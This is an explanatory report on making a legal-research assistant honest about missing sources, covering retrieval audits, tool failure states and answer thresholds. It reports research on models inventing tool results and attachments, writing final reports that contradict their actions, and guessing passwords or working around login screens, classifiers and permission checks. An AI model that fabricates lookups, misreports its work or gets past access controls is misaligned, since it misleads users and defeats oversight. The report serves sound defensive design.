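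Carmel and Yom-Tov (2010), in *Estimating The Query Difficulty For Information Retrieval*, reported that the best predictors of query difficulty were still too inaccurate for wide use, and named missing content as one reason. Newer search engines haven't solved the problem. Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, tested predictors on four public collections, with both keyword and neural search. Some predictors measured the spread of the top scores, and others measured how much the results changed when the system added words to the query. A few worked moderately well on collections of news and government documents but not on two web collections. The choice of collection affected accuracy more than anything else, so a firm can't assume that a predictor that works on public data will work on its own files.

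A medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar gave similarly discouraging results. The system, described in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), runs offline on an Android device and searches 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guidelines and reference works. Ren wanted it to ignore its search results when the retrieval scores were low, but a relevant passage outscored an irrelevant one only 72 percent of the time. A loose cutoff kept 90 percent of the fully relevant passages, but three-quarters of what it kept was not fully relevant. The strictest cutoff discarded about three-quarters of the fully relevant passages, and most of what it kept was still not fully relevant. Scores that can't reliably identify a relevant passage are unlikely to show that the collection lacks one.

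### Searching again with new questions

A more direct approach is to ask related questions and see what the original search left out. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, built an audit of this kind at the bank JPMorgan Chase. They define a retrieval gap as a topic that is relevant to the question, that at least one document in the index covers, and that none of the originally retrieved documents covers. The audit then works as follows:

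1. The assistant runs as usual. In the standard setting, it retrieves ten documents and writes an answer.
2. A language model lists the topics in the answer and adds any that appear in the retrieved documents but not in the answer. This list is the topic registry. The model also records the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
3. The model writes five probing questions about aspects that the registry lacks. Each must include one of the recorded names, numbers or dates word for word. The questions also have to differ in kind, so one might relax a condition in the original question and another might tighten it.
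4. The same search engine retrieves up to 50 documents for each probing question, and the system discards any it has already seen.
5. A judge model reads each remaining document and labels it a new topic, a subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. After merging duplicates, the system adds the new topics and subtopics to the registry and counts them as gaps.
6. The loop repeats until a round adds nothing, or until it reaches three rounds or 50 topics. If the first search returned nothing, or the first answer said that the context was insufficient, the loop runs at least twice.

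One bank user searched for "idr news", meaning news about the Indonesian rupiah. The assistant's answer covered central bank policy, pressure on the currency and analysts' forecasts. The first round of probing questions added five topics, including the effect of a weaker rupiah on property developers' debt. The second round added none, so the audit stopped.

### What Re:CAP finds and what it costs

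Joshi and colleagues tested the audit on public datasets whose relevant documents are already labeled. They counted how many of the relevant documents Re:CAP found were missing from the top 500 results of BM25, a standard keyword search, and how many were missing from the top 500 results of keyword, vector and hybrid search alike.

| Dataset | Re:CAP's relevant documents that keyword search missed | Re:CAP's relevant documents that all three searches missed |
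|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| MuSiQue | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| TREC-COVID, on pandemic research | 48.0% | 21.2% |

The percentages are shares of the relevant documents that Re:CAP found, not of all the relevant documents in the index. The keyword column also overstates the method's benefit, because Re:CAP's hybrid search would have found some documents that keywords miss even without the probing questions. The last column is the fairer test, and it shows that new questions can find documents that a much longer list of results for the original question doesn't include.

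On MuSiQue, Re:CAP found 90.1 percent of the relevant documents after looking at an average of 238 documents per question, while a single hybrid search returning 500 documents found 77.2 percent. On TREC-COVID, where a question has about 493 relevant documents, Re:CAP found slightly fewer than the keyword search, 22.1 percent against 24.1 percent, but it was useful because it found different ones.

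To check whether these documents were useful, three annotators read 123 that all three searches had missed. They judged by majority vote that 78.9 percent added a relevant fact missing from the original answer. Of 180 documents from real use at the bank, 73.9 percent did. So most of the gaps were real, but a new fact doesn't necessarily mean the original answer was wrong or that the user needed more.

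The audit found at least one gap for 98.5 percent of a sample of 200 questions from a news assistant at the bank, so an assistant can't use the presence of a gap to decide when to abstain. The audit is more useful for comparing two versions of a search engine on the same questions, although the number of gaps is a rough measure even for this. On MuSiQue, the difference in the number of gaps between keyword and hybrid search was only about 1.5 times the variation between identical runs.

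Re:CAP makes 250 to 500 model calls per question, nearly all of them to judge documents, and costs between $0.59 and $2.05 per question on the public datasets. One long question at the bank cost $24.86. Using a smaller model throughout cut the cost by a factor of 4.6 and lowered the share of relevant documents found on HotpotQA by only about half a percentage point. The method is still too expensive to run on every question, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it as a periodic audit on a sample, for instance before a firm changes its index or search engine.

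The audit can also miss gaps. On the multi-hop datasets, 95.3 percent of the relevant documents that Re:CAP failed to find never reached the judge, because no probing question retrieved them. One cause was that the probing questions repeated a name the assistant had invented in its first answer. An invented case name could misdirect an audit of a legal assistant in the same way.

In another test, Joshi and colleagues removed relevant passages from the first results for 91 questions, and the loop found at least 98 percent of them again. The test was easy, though, because the same search engine had already ranked those passages in its top ten.

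A more serious limit for questions about Judge Reyes is that Re:CAP counts kinds of information, not individual documents. If the index held ten of her orders and the search returned eight, the registry would treat the topic as covered, even though a lawyer who wanted to know how often she grants a motion would need the other two.

### Pooling several search engines

A pooled audit runs the same question through several search engines and combines the results. For the Zanzibar assistant, Ren took 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya and combined the top 20 passages from each of seven retrievers. A language model graded the passages for relevance from 0 to 6. The combined results included a passage graded at least 3, the lenient standard, for 96.5 percent of the cases. They included one graded at least 5, the strict standard for complete and specific content, for 89.4 percent.

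Ren treats the remaining 3.5 and 10.6 percent as gaps that only new documents could fill. That goes beyond the evidence, because a passage that all seven retrievers missed would look the same as one that the collection lacks. The true shares could therefore be smaller.

Grading errors bias the estimate in the other direction. A question counts as covered if even one of up to 140 passages gets a high enough grade. If the grader wrongly passed 1 percent of irrelevant passages, a question with 100 irrelevant passages and no relevant ones would have a 63 percent chance of counting as covered. A firm running this kind of audit should have someone read the highest-graded passage for each question, or at least for a sample of questions.

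Even when the pool contains a passage, the assistant may not find it. Ren described the same pregnant patient first as having "severe nausea" and then as having "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The first wording retrieved treatment advice, and the assistant named several suitable drugs. The second retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the assistant said only that the patient would get "an antiemetic". The collection held the treatment advice both times, so rewording the question would have closed this gap with little effort.

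Sometimes the search finds the right document and the needed fact is still missing. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined 6,401 reasoning steps on MuSiQue. In 30.7 percent of them, the search didn't return the passage the dataset lists as the source. In another 27.3 percent, it returned the passage, but a judge model decided the retrieved text didn't answer that step.

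Some of those decisions are probably mistakes, since the dataset lists these passages because they support the step, and the judge was stricter than human annotators. Still, an audit that only counts retrieved documents can overstate the information the assistant has. For example, if the order in a legal file reads "for the reasons stated at the hearing", a lawyer who wants the reasons needs the transcript.

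### Estimating what every search missed

A pooled audit can use the overlap between its searches to estimate how many documents all of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a keyword search finds 60 relevant opinions, a vector search finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The vector search found 40 of the keyword search's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant opinions in the index, then its 50 opinions are two-thirds of the total, which must be 75. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number each search found and *m* for the number both found, the estimate is

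*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75.

Together, the searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 of an estimated 75 opinions, so they missed about 5. Allowing only for chance, the total could plausibly be from 70 to about 81.

The calculation assumes that the searches miss independently. If they tend to find the same easy documents, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Let *N* be the true total, *p*₁ and *p*₂ the shares that each search finds, and *p*₁₂ the share that both find. Then, roughly,

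*N̂* ≈ *N* × *p*₁*p*₂ / *p*₁₂.

Independence means that *p*₁₂ equals *p*₁*p*₂, so the estimate is right on average. Now suppose the index has 100 relevant opinions. Half of them name Judge Reyes, and each search finds 90 percent of these. The other half call her "the trial court", and each search finds only 30 percent of these. Each search then finds about 60 opinions, and about 45 are on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The searches found 75 between them, so the firm would conclude they had missed 5 when they had missed 25.

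A document that neither search can reach has no effect on the estimate. If the index in the original example held another 25 opinions that neither search could match, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate would still be 75. The estimate can also be too high if one search favors old opinions and the other favors new ones, because few opinions will appear on both lists. But two searches of the same index usually give an estimate that is too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

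There is good evidence that vector search has trouble finding some documents whatever the question. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) searched for people, places and other entities with Wikipedia pages, using related entities as queries. For example, a search for Romanesque architecture should find a particular Romanesque church. Each search ranked the target among 800 candidates, the rest unrelated to the query, and succeeded if the target was in the top 50. Contriever, a widely used retriever, succeeded only about 11 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a random ranking.

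Entities that searches often missed had vectors in particular regions, so a small model could predict from an entity's vector alone how often searches would find it, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78. Every retriever tested had such regions, including the strongest. Repeating a search with the same retriever may therefore keep missing the same document. This doesn't prove that different retrievers miss the same documents, and queries made from related entities differ from a lawyer's questions.

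Taghavi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding background from Wikipedia to the indexed text of hard-to-find entities. A firm could similarly add the judge's name to each opinion in its files that mentions only "the trial court".

Capture-recapture is more reliable when the searches are likely to fail for different reasons. Changing the search engine helps, but the Re:CAP results suggest it isn't enough. On TREC-COVID, three engines given the same question all missed documents that new questions then found. A firm could also vary the question, using the judge's name in one search and describing the legal issue without naming her in another. Someone has to check which results are relevant, because an irrelevant document that appears on only one list makes the estimate too high.

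### Finding out what lies outside the index

Capture-recapture cannot estimate how many documents the collection lacks. If the index has none of Judge Reyes's orders, both searches find zero relevant orders and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Probing questions and pooled search engines have the same limit. Joshi and colleagues state that Re:CAP measures "*retrieval* gaps, not *corpus* gaps". To estimate collection coverage, the firm needs a list of documents that someone made without looking at the index.

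The documents the firm already has often contain part of such a list. An appellate opinion usually identifies the ruling under review by its court, date and case number. A program could extract these details from every opinion, compare them with the index, and list the rulings it can't match. The assistant could then tell the lawyer that a particular ruling exists but the firm doesn't have it.

The same approach works for company records. A contract that refers to "Schedule B" shows that the parties at least planned a Schedule B. If a file has Amendments 1, 2 and 4 to a lease, there was probably an Amendment 3, although someone may have skipped the number or withdrawn the draft.

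References like these can show that documents are missing, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share is missing. Appellate opinions mostly identify orders that someone appealed, which is the same skewed sample as before. A list built from them would omit the other orders, so the firm would underestimate how much is missing.

A random sample from a complete outside list avoids this. The firm's coverage record marks its coverage of other trial judges' orders as "unknown". Suppose the firm draws 200 such rulings at random from the court's docket and finds 6 of them in its index. Its collection coverage for rulings of this kind is then about 3 percent, and probably between 1 and 6 percent. The firm can replace "unknown" with this estimate after perhaps a day's work. The estimate is also a sensible starting value of *h* for a question about a ruling chosen without regard to what the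 firm holds.

The sample has to match the kind of question lawyers ask. The collection may hold 3 percent of all rulings but 10 percent of arbitration rulings, because the firm handles many arbitration cases. If lawyers mostly ask about arbitration, the firm should sample those rulings separately. It should also repeat the check after adding a large batch of documents, because the old figure will no longer apply.

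### When to stop searching

If the answer may be in the index, a few more searches are worthwhile, especially where something seems to be missing. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect reasoning steps whose passages lacked the needed fact. At those steps, the system fetched 20 more candidates and re-ranked them with a more accurate model. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 51.8 to 60.3 percent. Doing the same at every step gave 60.9 percent but needed twice as many extra searches.

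Searching can make models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable ones asked about unknowable things such as future events, relied on a false premise, or left out necessary details. With access to search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but their rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

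When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse. o4-mini is now an old model, and an unanswerable question differs from one whose source exists but is out of reach. In both cases, though, each search returns more text on the topic, none of which can settle the question.

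Whether a model abstains depends more on what the search returns than on how much it returns. Xie and colleagues sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. The six models they tested abstained on 16 to 20 percent of unanswerable questions when the search returned only documents that seemed to support an answer, and on 89 to 99 percent when it returned only documents indicating that there was no answer. The questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole difference. Documents indicating that there is no answer are also rare, because people seldom write down what isn't known or what a collection doesn't contain.

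Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question, but abstention rose only from 50.2 to 53.8 percent. They suggest that the new documents may have ranked too low or been outnumbered. An instruction to consider abstaining raised abstention further, to 60.2 percent, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

The search tool could also attach the relevant line of a coverage record, such as "this index has no orders by trial judges", to its results, an option they didn't test. The model would then see the line every time, however the search ranked it.

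An agent can also search too much after it has found the answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on difficult questions about a fixed collection of roughly 100,000 documents. In one comparison, the conversation already contained a wrong answer, and each search returned either 5 or 20 results. With 20 results, the share of answer-bearing documents that the agents retrieved rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about half a point, well within the margin of error.

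One reason is that agents don't always read the pages they retrieve. Search results showed only a title and a short preview, so an agent had to open a page to see more. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. An agent can therefore log "searched, no answer found" even though a page with the answer was in its results. Before a firm concludes that its collection lacks a document, it should check which results the agent opened.

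Giving the agents the decisive passage directly helped far more, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with giving them an irrelevant passage. Yet in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. A limit on the number of searches therefore doesn't guarantee a usable reply, although these are fairly small models and small samples, and the failure may be uncommon in stronger agents.

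The assistant needs a stopping rule only for collections that the coverage record hasn't already ruled out. In those collections, it can try a few searches that differ in wording and method, read the most promising results, and stop when a new search adds nothing relevant. The right number of searches depends on how much harm missing a document would do, so a lawyer preparing an appeal may want ten, while two are enough for a quick factual question.

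The system should also record why each search stopped. If the agent reaches its limit or returns an empty reply, ordinary code can label the search "incomplete" so that nobody later counts it as a failed search and concludes that the document isn't there.

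## Handling missing tools, files and permissions

A search can also fail before it reaches any collection. The docket service may be down, the lawyer may have forgotten to attach the order she asked about, or a permission setting may hide the file from her. These problems are often easy to fix, but only if the assistant reports that something is missing. It may instead write as if it had read the source.

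### How a model invents a lookup

A language model can't open a file or query a database by itself. The software around it gives it a list of tools, such as a court docket search. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and any details the tool needs, such as a case number. The software pauses the model, runs the search and adds the result to the text, and then the model continues writing.

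A tool result reaches the model as text in a familiar format, so the model can also write one itself. This can happen when the software never runs the model's request because the tool isn't connected or an error cancelled the call. For example, the model might write a docket search for *Harmon v. Delgado* followed by an entry dated May 14 granting the motion, although no search was run. The rest of the answer will then treat that entry as evidence. The model can make the same mistake in ordinary prose by writing "I've reviewed the attached order" when there is no attachment.

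Inventing a lookup is worse than getting a fact wrong because it also misstates what the assistant consulted. A lawyer who knows the assistant is guessing about a ruling will probably check it, but she has much less reason to check a ruling the assistant says it found on the county docket. The invented entry can also pass a sufficiency check, since it contains a complete answer to the question. In the State Farm case, the lawyer said she had been wrong about what her tool was connected to, and an assistant that invents lookups encourages that mistake.

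An invented lookup is easier to detect than an invented fact. The software logs every call it runs, so if an answer relies on a docket search that isn't in the log, the software can block the answer without knowing whether the ruling is real. It can also stop the model as soon as the model finishes a request, so that only the tool can supply the result. That won't prevent the model from falsely writing "I checked the docket", so the software still needs to compare the answer's claims with the log.

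### Tests with missing inputs

Anthropic calls this failure input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with two sets of 500 prompts. The first set required tools the model didn't have, for tasks such as reading a file, running code or querying a database. The second referred to missing context, such as an absent attachment or a template with unfilled placeholders. The score was the share of prompts on which the model avoided hallucinating.

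On the 500 prompts that required an unavailable tool, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 26.0 percent, hallucinating on about 370 of them. Earlier models often wrote out both the tool request and a made-up result. Mythos Preview scored 84.8 percent on these prompts and 93.8 percent on the missing-context prompts. When it lacked a tool, it typically said so and offered an alternative. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 89.5 percent on the unavailable-tool prompts; the 92 percent in the title comes from a different test.

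That is a large improvement, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the model before it, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will help. Even at 89.5 percent, the model hallucinated on about one prompt in ten.

These percentages can't be extended to Anthropic's later models. The honesty chapters in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have no separate test with the two prompt sets. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their card, published in September, measures input hallucination as part of a broad audit. Another model probes the tested model in about 4,100 sessions, sometimes with real tools on an isolated computer, and a judge model scores each session. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models.

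The audit is closer to real use than a list of single prompts, but its definition is broader and includes misreporting a file that the model did read. The judge also scores nearly every session on every measure, whether or not the session involves a missing file, so the result is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure how likely a model is to invent an attachment. The audit predates Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which may do better.

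Anthropic also checked how often a model's final report contradicted what the model had done during training tasks. In the task environments both models shared, this happened in 0.59 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the check to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Models that make things up may not always be simply confused. Anthropic examined sessions that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a method that turns a model's activations into plain-language descriptions. In some sessions, the model made something up while its activations indicated that the material was fabricated. The sessions were chosen because they looked concerning, so they don't show how common this is.

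OpenAI reported a similar test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI also simulated broken web-browsing tools by disabling them or making them return error codes. Both models are now old, but a firm could easily repeat the missing-image test on its own assistant by removing the attachments from 100 real requests and counting how often the assistant describes them anyway.

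If a test prompt requires a single number as the answer, the model can't report a missing chart without disobeying the instruction. Any form an assistant fills in should therefore accept "source missing" as a value.

### LayerRAG-Bench

The inputs in these tests are visibly missing. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested a wider range of faults, including some that leave no trace in the text the model receives. The benchmark has 80 invented company policies in areas such as returns, security and paid time off. Each policy has a current document, an outdated document and three versions of a question, making 160 documents and 240 tasks. Shams ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every task under normal conditions and with each of eight faults.

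Each combination ran in two modes. In strict mode, the software rejected any tool output that didn't match the expected format. In repair mode, it first tried to correct the format.

| Condition | Success in strict mode | Success in repair mode |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Documents that conflict | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Corrupted document labels | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Partial output after a timeout | 31.4% | 30.8% |
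| Changed output format | 0% | 91.3% |
| No tool output | 0% | 0% |
| Permission denied | 0% | 0% |
| Outdated index | 0% | 0% |
| Context from the wrong session | 0% | 0% |

Repair solved the format problem because the answer was still in the tool's output. It couldn't recover a document that the tool never returned or that the user didn't have permission to see.

An answer counted as a success only if it was correct, cited retrieved evidence, and came from a run in which the system had retrieved the required documents and every tool call was valid. Abstentions counted as failures, even when the permission check had correctly withheld the document, so the 0 percent for denied permissions doesn't mean that the models guessed.

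The models probably never received those cases. Of the 38,880 runs, 10,800 ended before the software had built a prompt, because retrieval was unavailable or invalid. That is exactly the number of runs in five of the table's 18 result cells. These are most likely the two for denied permissions, the two for missing output, and the one for a changed format in strict mode. If so, the benchmark shows that software can stop safely at these faults, but not what the models would have done if the software had let them continue.

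The outdated index and the wrong session are more informative about the models. With an outdated index, only 15 of 2,160 runs in strict mode and 9 in repair mode produced an answer that the retrieved documents supported but that still failed. In Shams's example, the correct answer was 45 days, but the system returned "unknown". The documents carried operational metadata, which may have shown the models that the policies were out of date.

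When the context came from the wrong session, 77.6 percent of strict runs and 78.8 percent of repair runs gave answers that the retrieved text supported but that still failed. In one case, the model answered 30 days when the correct answer was 45. A check that only compares the answer with the retrieved text would approve this answer. The models had little chance of noticing the error because the text looked like ordinary policies. One question appears word for word in both the returns and legal tasks, with a different correct answer in each.

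The policies are artificial, and the three versions of each question are closely related, so the exact rates won't carry over to a law firm. The contrast is still useful, because a model can sometimes use a label that marks a document as outdated but can't use a session number that the software never shows it.

### Which faults the model can detect

A builder can work out who has to detect a fault by asking what reaches the model.

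| Fault | What the model receives | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent attachment | A request that mentions a file, but no file | The model or the software |
| Tool not connected | A tool list without the tool | The model or the software |
| Failed call, reported as an error | An error message | The model or the software |
| Failed call, reported as an empty list | The same list as after a search with no matches | The software only |
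| Permission filter | The remaining passages | The software only |
| Partial output | A shorter list, possibly with no sign that it is incomplete | Usually the software only |
| Outdated index | An old document | The model, if the document's date or status shows the problem |
| Wrong session | Plausible text from another matter | The software, and occasionally the model |

Permission filters are especially hard to notice. Many search systems remove the documents a user may not see before they rank the rest. If an index has 40 relevant orders by a judge and a lawyer may see only five of them, a search for the top ten can return those five and five less relevant documents. The list has the usual length, so the model has no sign that anything is missing. It may then describe the judge's record from only those five orders.

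Filtering after the ranking might leave only three of ten passages, but the model's input still wouldn't show whether the other seven were restricted or didn't exist. In either design, the software that applied the filter has to include that fact in the model's input.

### Returning explicit states

If every tool returns a status along with its results, an empty list no longer has to stand for several different events. Four statuses cover most cases.

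| State | What happened | What the assistant can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No match | The search finished and found nothing | The document isn't in the part searched, unless the search missed it |
| Not authorized | The user or the assistant lacks permission | Nothing about what the documents contain |
| Not searched | The tool was not connected, or the system skipped the source | Nothing about whether the document exists |
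| Failed | The search began but didn't finish | Nothing yet, so try again |

A fifth state, "partial", is useful when a timeout lets only some of the results through. The assistant can quote those results but shouldn't present their count as the total. If three orders came back, it should say "at least three orders", because there may be more.

For decades, web servers have used different codes for different failures. A server returns 404 when it can't find a page, 403 when it refuses access, and 504 when another server takes too long to reply. This distinction is often lost when a programmer writes a search tool that catches every error and returns an empty list so that the program won't crash. Returning an empty list is convenient in ordinary software, but a model will probably treat it as evidence that nothing exists.

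Even a reliable service can produce many false absences this way. Suppose a firm looks up 1,000 cases, of which 950 have a ruling, and 5 percent of the calls fail. If failed calls return empty lists, the firm will get about 98 empty lists, roughly 48 of them for cases that do have a ruling. An assistant that reported "no ruling" for every empty list would be wrong in almost half of those reports.

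Suppose a lawyer asks in September 2026 whether Judge Reyes has ruled on the arbitration motion in *Harmon v. Delgado* since the end of June. The assistant has four possible sources.

| Source | Result without states | Result with states |
|---|---|---|
| Appellate opinions | Empty list | No match in opinions through September 9 |
| County docket service | Empty list | Failed, timed out twice |
| Register of the judge's rulings | Empty list | Not searched, copy ends June 30 |
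| Files of the firm's other clients | Empty list | Not authorized for this user |

Without the states, the assistant has only four empty lists, which together suggest that there was no ruling, and it is likely to reply, "Judge Reyes has not ruled on the motion since June." With them, it can reply, "I don't know whether Judge Reyes has ruled since June. The county docket service timed out twice, and our copy of the register ends on June 30. I can try the docket again, or you can ask the clerk." This reply leaves out the restricted files because mentioning them could reveal something about another client.

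A status should also include what the tool searched and which filters it applied. In LayerRAG-Bench, when Shams restricted the search to documents labeled with the right policy area, the correct document ranked first for 95.4 percent of tasks. After the labels were corrupted, it never ranked in the top three. A bare "no match" from such a search would be technically true but misleading. If the status is instead "no match among documents labeled *legal*", the assistant can see that it could search again without the filter.

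Shams also tested software controls in a small experiment with LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. The controls examined the evidence and then allowed an answer, abstained, rejected the evidence, or retried a limited number of times. The experiment ran eight tasks under nine conditions, for a total of 72 cases. A response counted as appropriate if it was a correct answer when the evidence was usable or a structured non-answer when it wasn't. The ordinary system responded appropriately in 36 cases, and the system with controls did so in all 72. The number of strictly correct answers barely changed, from 25 to 24, so the benefit came from stopping unsafe answers.

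This result is encouraging, but a perfect score on eight tasks with one model is weak evidence of how a system would perform in real use. The experiment also used the kinds of faults that the controls were built to handle, and a real service can fail in ways that no rule covers.

### When a model tries to get around a denial

A model may still try to get in after a clear denial. Anthropic gave its models tasks on a simulated computer that showed a login screen, but didn't give them a password. Every Claude model tested tried to guess the login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the login screen in about 20 percent of runs.

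Anthropic traced the behavior to training. A small fraction of the training tasks had the same flaw, a login screen without credentials, so they rewarded models for guessing common passwords such as "admin123". The company has temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments from future runs because they encouraged or allowed this or other kinds of cheating. Monitoring of actual use inside Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions.

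The result is a strong reason to enforce permissions in software, even though a login screen on a simulated computer is quite different from a document search, and an assistant that can only call a search tool has fewer ways to get around restrictions. The search tool should check the lawyer's rights before any restricted text reaches the model. An instruction such as "don't use the other client's file" is too weak if the file is already in the prompt. The assistant also shouldn't have broader access than the lawyer using it, because a workaround could then expose documents she isn't allowed to see.

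### Denying access that the model has

The opposite error is to tell the lawyer that a source is out of reach when it isn't. An assistant might write "I can't access court dockets" when the docket service is on its tool list, or ask for an order she attached three messages earlier. Because of this false denial, she goes to the clerk for something the assistant could have found in seconds.

There are several likely reasons a model would report that a source is unavailable when it should be available. The model may have learned stock phrases about lacking internet access from the replies of older chatbots that did lack it. A long session can push an attachment out of the text the model can still read. After one timeout, an agent may treat a service as broken for the rest of the conversation. The software can also wrongly deny access. If an index copies a law firm's permission list once a night,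 a lawyer who gained access to a file in the morning will be denied until the next day.

Anthropic's two prompt sets can't detect false denials, where a model says it lacks an input it has, because the needed input is missing from every prompt. A model that always claimed to have no tools would score 100 percent on the unavailable-tool set. Running each prompt twice, once with the tool connected and once without it, would be a better test because such a model would fail every prompt with the tool connected.

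False denials can outnumber invented results because most tools work most of the time. Suppose a firm's lawyers ask 1,000 questions that need the docket service, and it is unavailable for 50 of them. A model with Mythos Preview's score would invent a result for about 8 of those 50. If the same model wrongly denied having access for 5 percent of the other 950, it would produce about 48 false denials. An invented docket entry can do far more damage than an unnecessary call to the clerk, but lawyers who often see false denials may stop believing the model when it really lacks access.

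The software can also use the log that reveals invented lookups to catch many false denials. If a reply says the docket service is unavailable, the software can check whether the service is connected and whether a recent call failed. If the service is connected and no recent call failed, the software can have the model try the search before the lawyer sees the reply. For failed calls, the status should include the time of the failure and when to retry, so that a brief outage in the morning doesn't lead to denials all afternoon.

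## Setting the threshold for answering

No threshold is needed when the log shows that the docket service failed or the coverage record shows that the collection has no trial orders, because ordinary code can then withhold the answer. Other evidence is numerical, such as a sufficiency score for the retrieved passages or the share of sampled answers that agree, and the builder has to decide how high the number must be before the assistant answers. The right level depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary abstention.

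### Selective prediction

Selective prediction pairs a predictor with a rule for releasing its answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, write the predictor as *f* and the rule, called a selector, as *g*. For a question *x*, the predictor produces the answer *f*(*x*), and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system releases it and 0 if the system abstains. Most selectors compare a confidence score *s*(*x*) with a threshold *τ*:

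*g*(*x*) = 1 if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

Two quantities describe the result. The answer rate is the share of questions that the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among the answers it releases:

answer rate = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

selective risk = P(*f*(*x*) is wrong | *g*(*x*) = 1).

Suppose an assistant drafts answers to ten questions, and when they are ranked from most to least confident, the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. If it releases all ten, the selective risk, or the share of released answers that are wrong, is 40 percent. If it releases only the top six, the risk falls to 17 percent, and for the top three it is zero. Plotting the risk against the answer rate at every possible threshold shows how many answers the assistant must withhold to reach a given risk. A perfect confidence score would rank all four wrong answers last, so the assistant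 could release six answers without an error.

Risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. Releasing the top four answers gives a risk of 25 percent, higher than releasing six, because the stricter threshold removes two right answers and keeps the wrong one.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes, a result known as Chow's rule. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, an abstention costs 1 and a wrong answer costs *k*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, releasing it costs *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

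*k*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*k*.

| Cost of a wrong answer, in abstentions | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

In the first row, the assistant should always answer, since a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention.

The rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold. If *k* is 5, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, because both are above 0.8. But the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. An error in the probability does harm when it moves an answer across the threshold, and an overconfident model will often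 put wrong answers above it.

A firm can also find a sensible threshold without trusting the probabilities. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that, under the optimal rule, the slope of the curve of errors against abstentions equals the error probability at which the system starts to abstain, which is 1/*k* here. If *k* is 5, answers at the threshold have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so withholding 100 more would prevent about 20 errors. The firm can measure the slope by tightening the threshold slightly on questions with known answers. If 100 more abstentions prevent only 10 errors, it takes 10 abstentions to avoid each error, and the change is worthwhile only if *k* is above 10.

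### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues use similar reasoning to score tests. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is above zero when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

To make some threshold *t* the best one, the test sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives a penalty of

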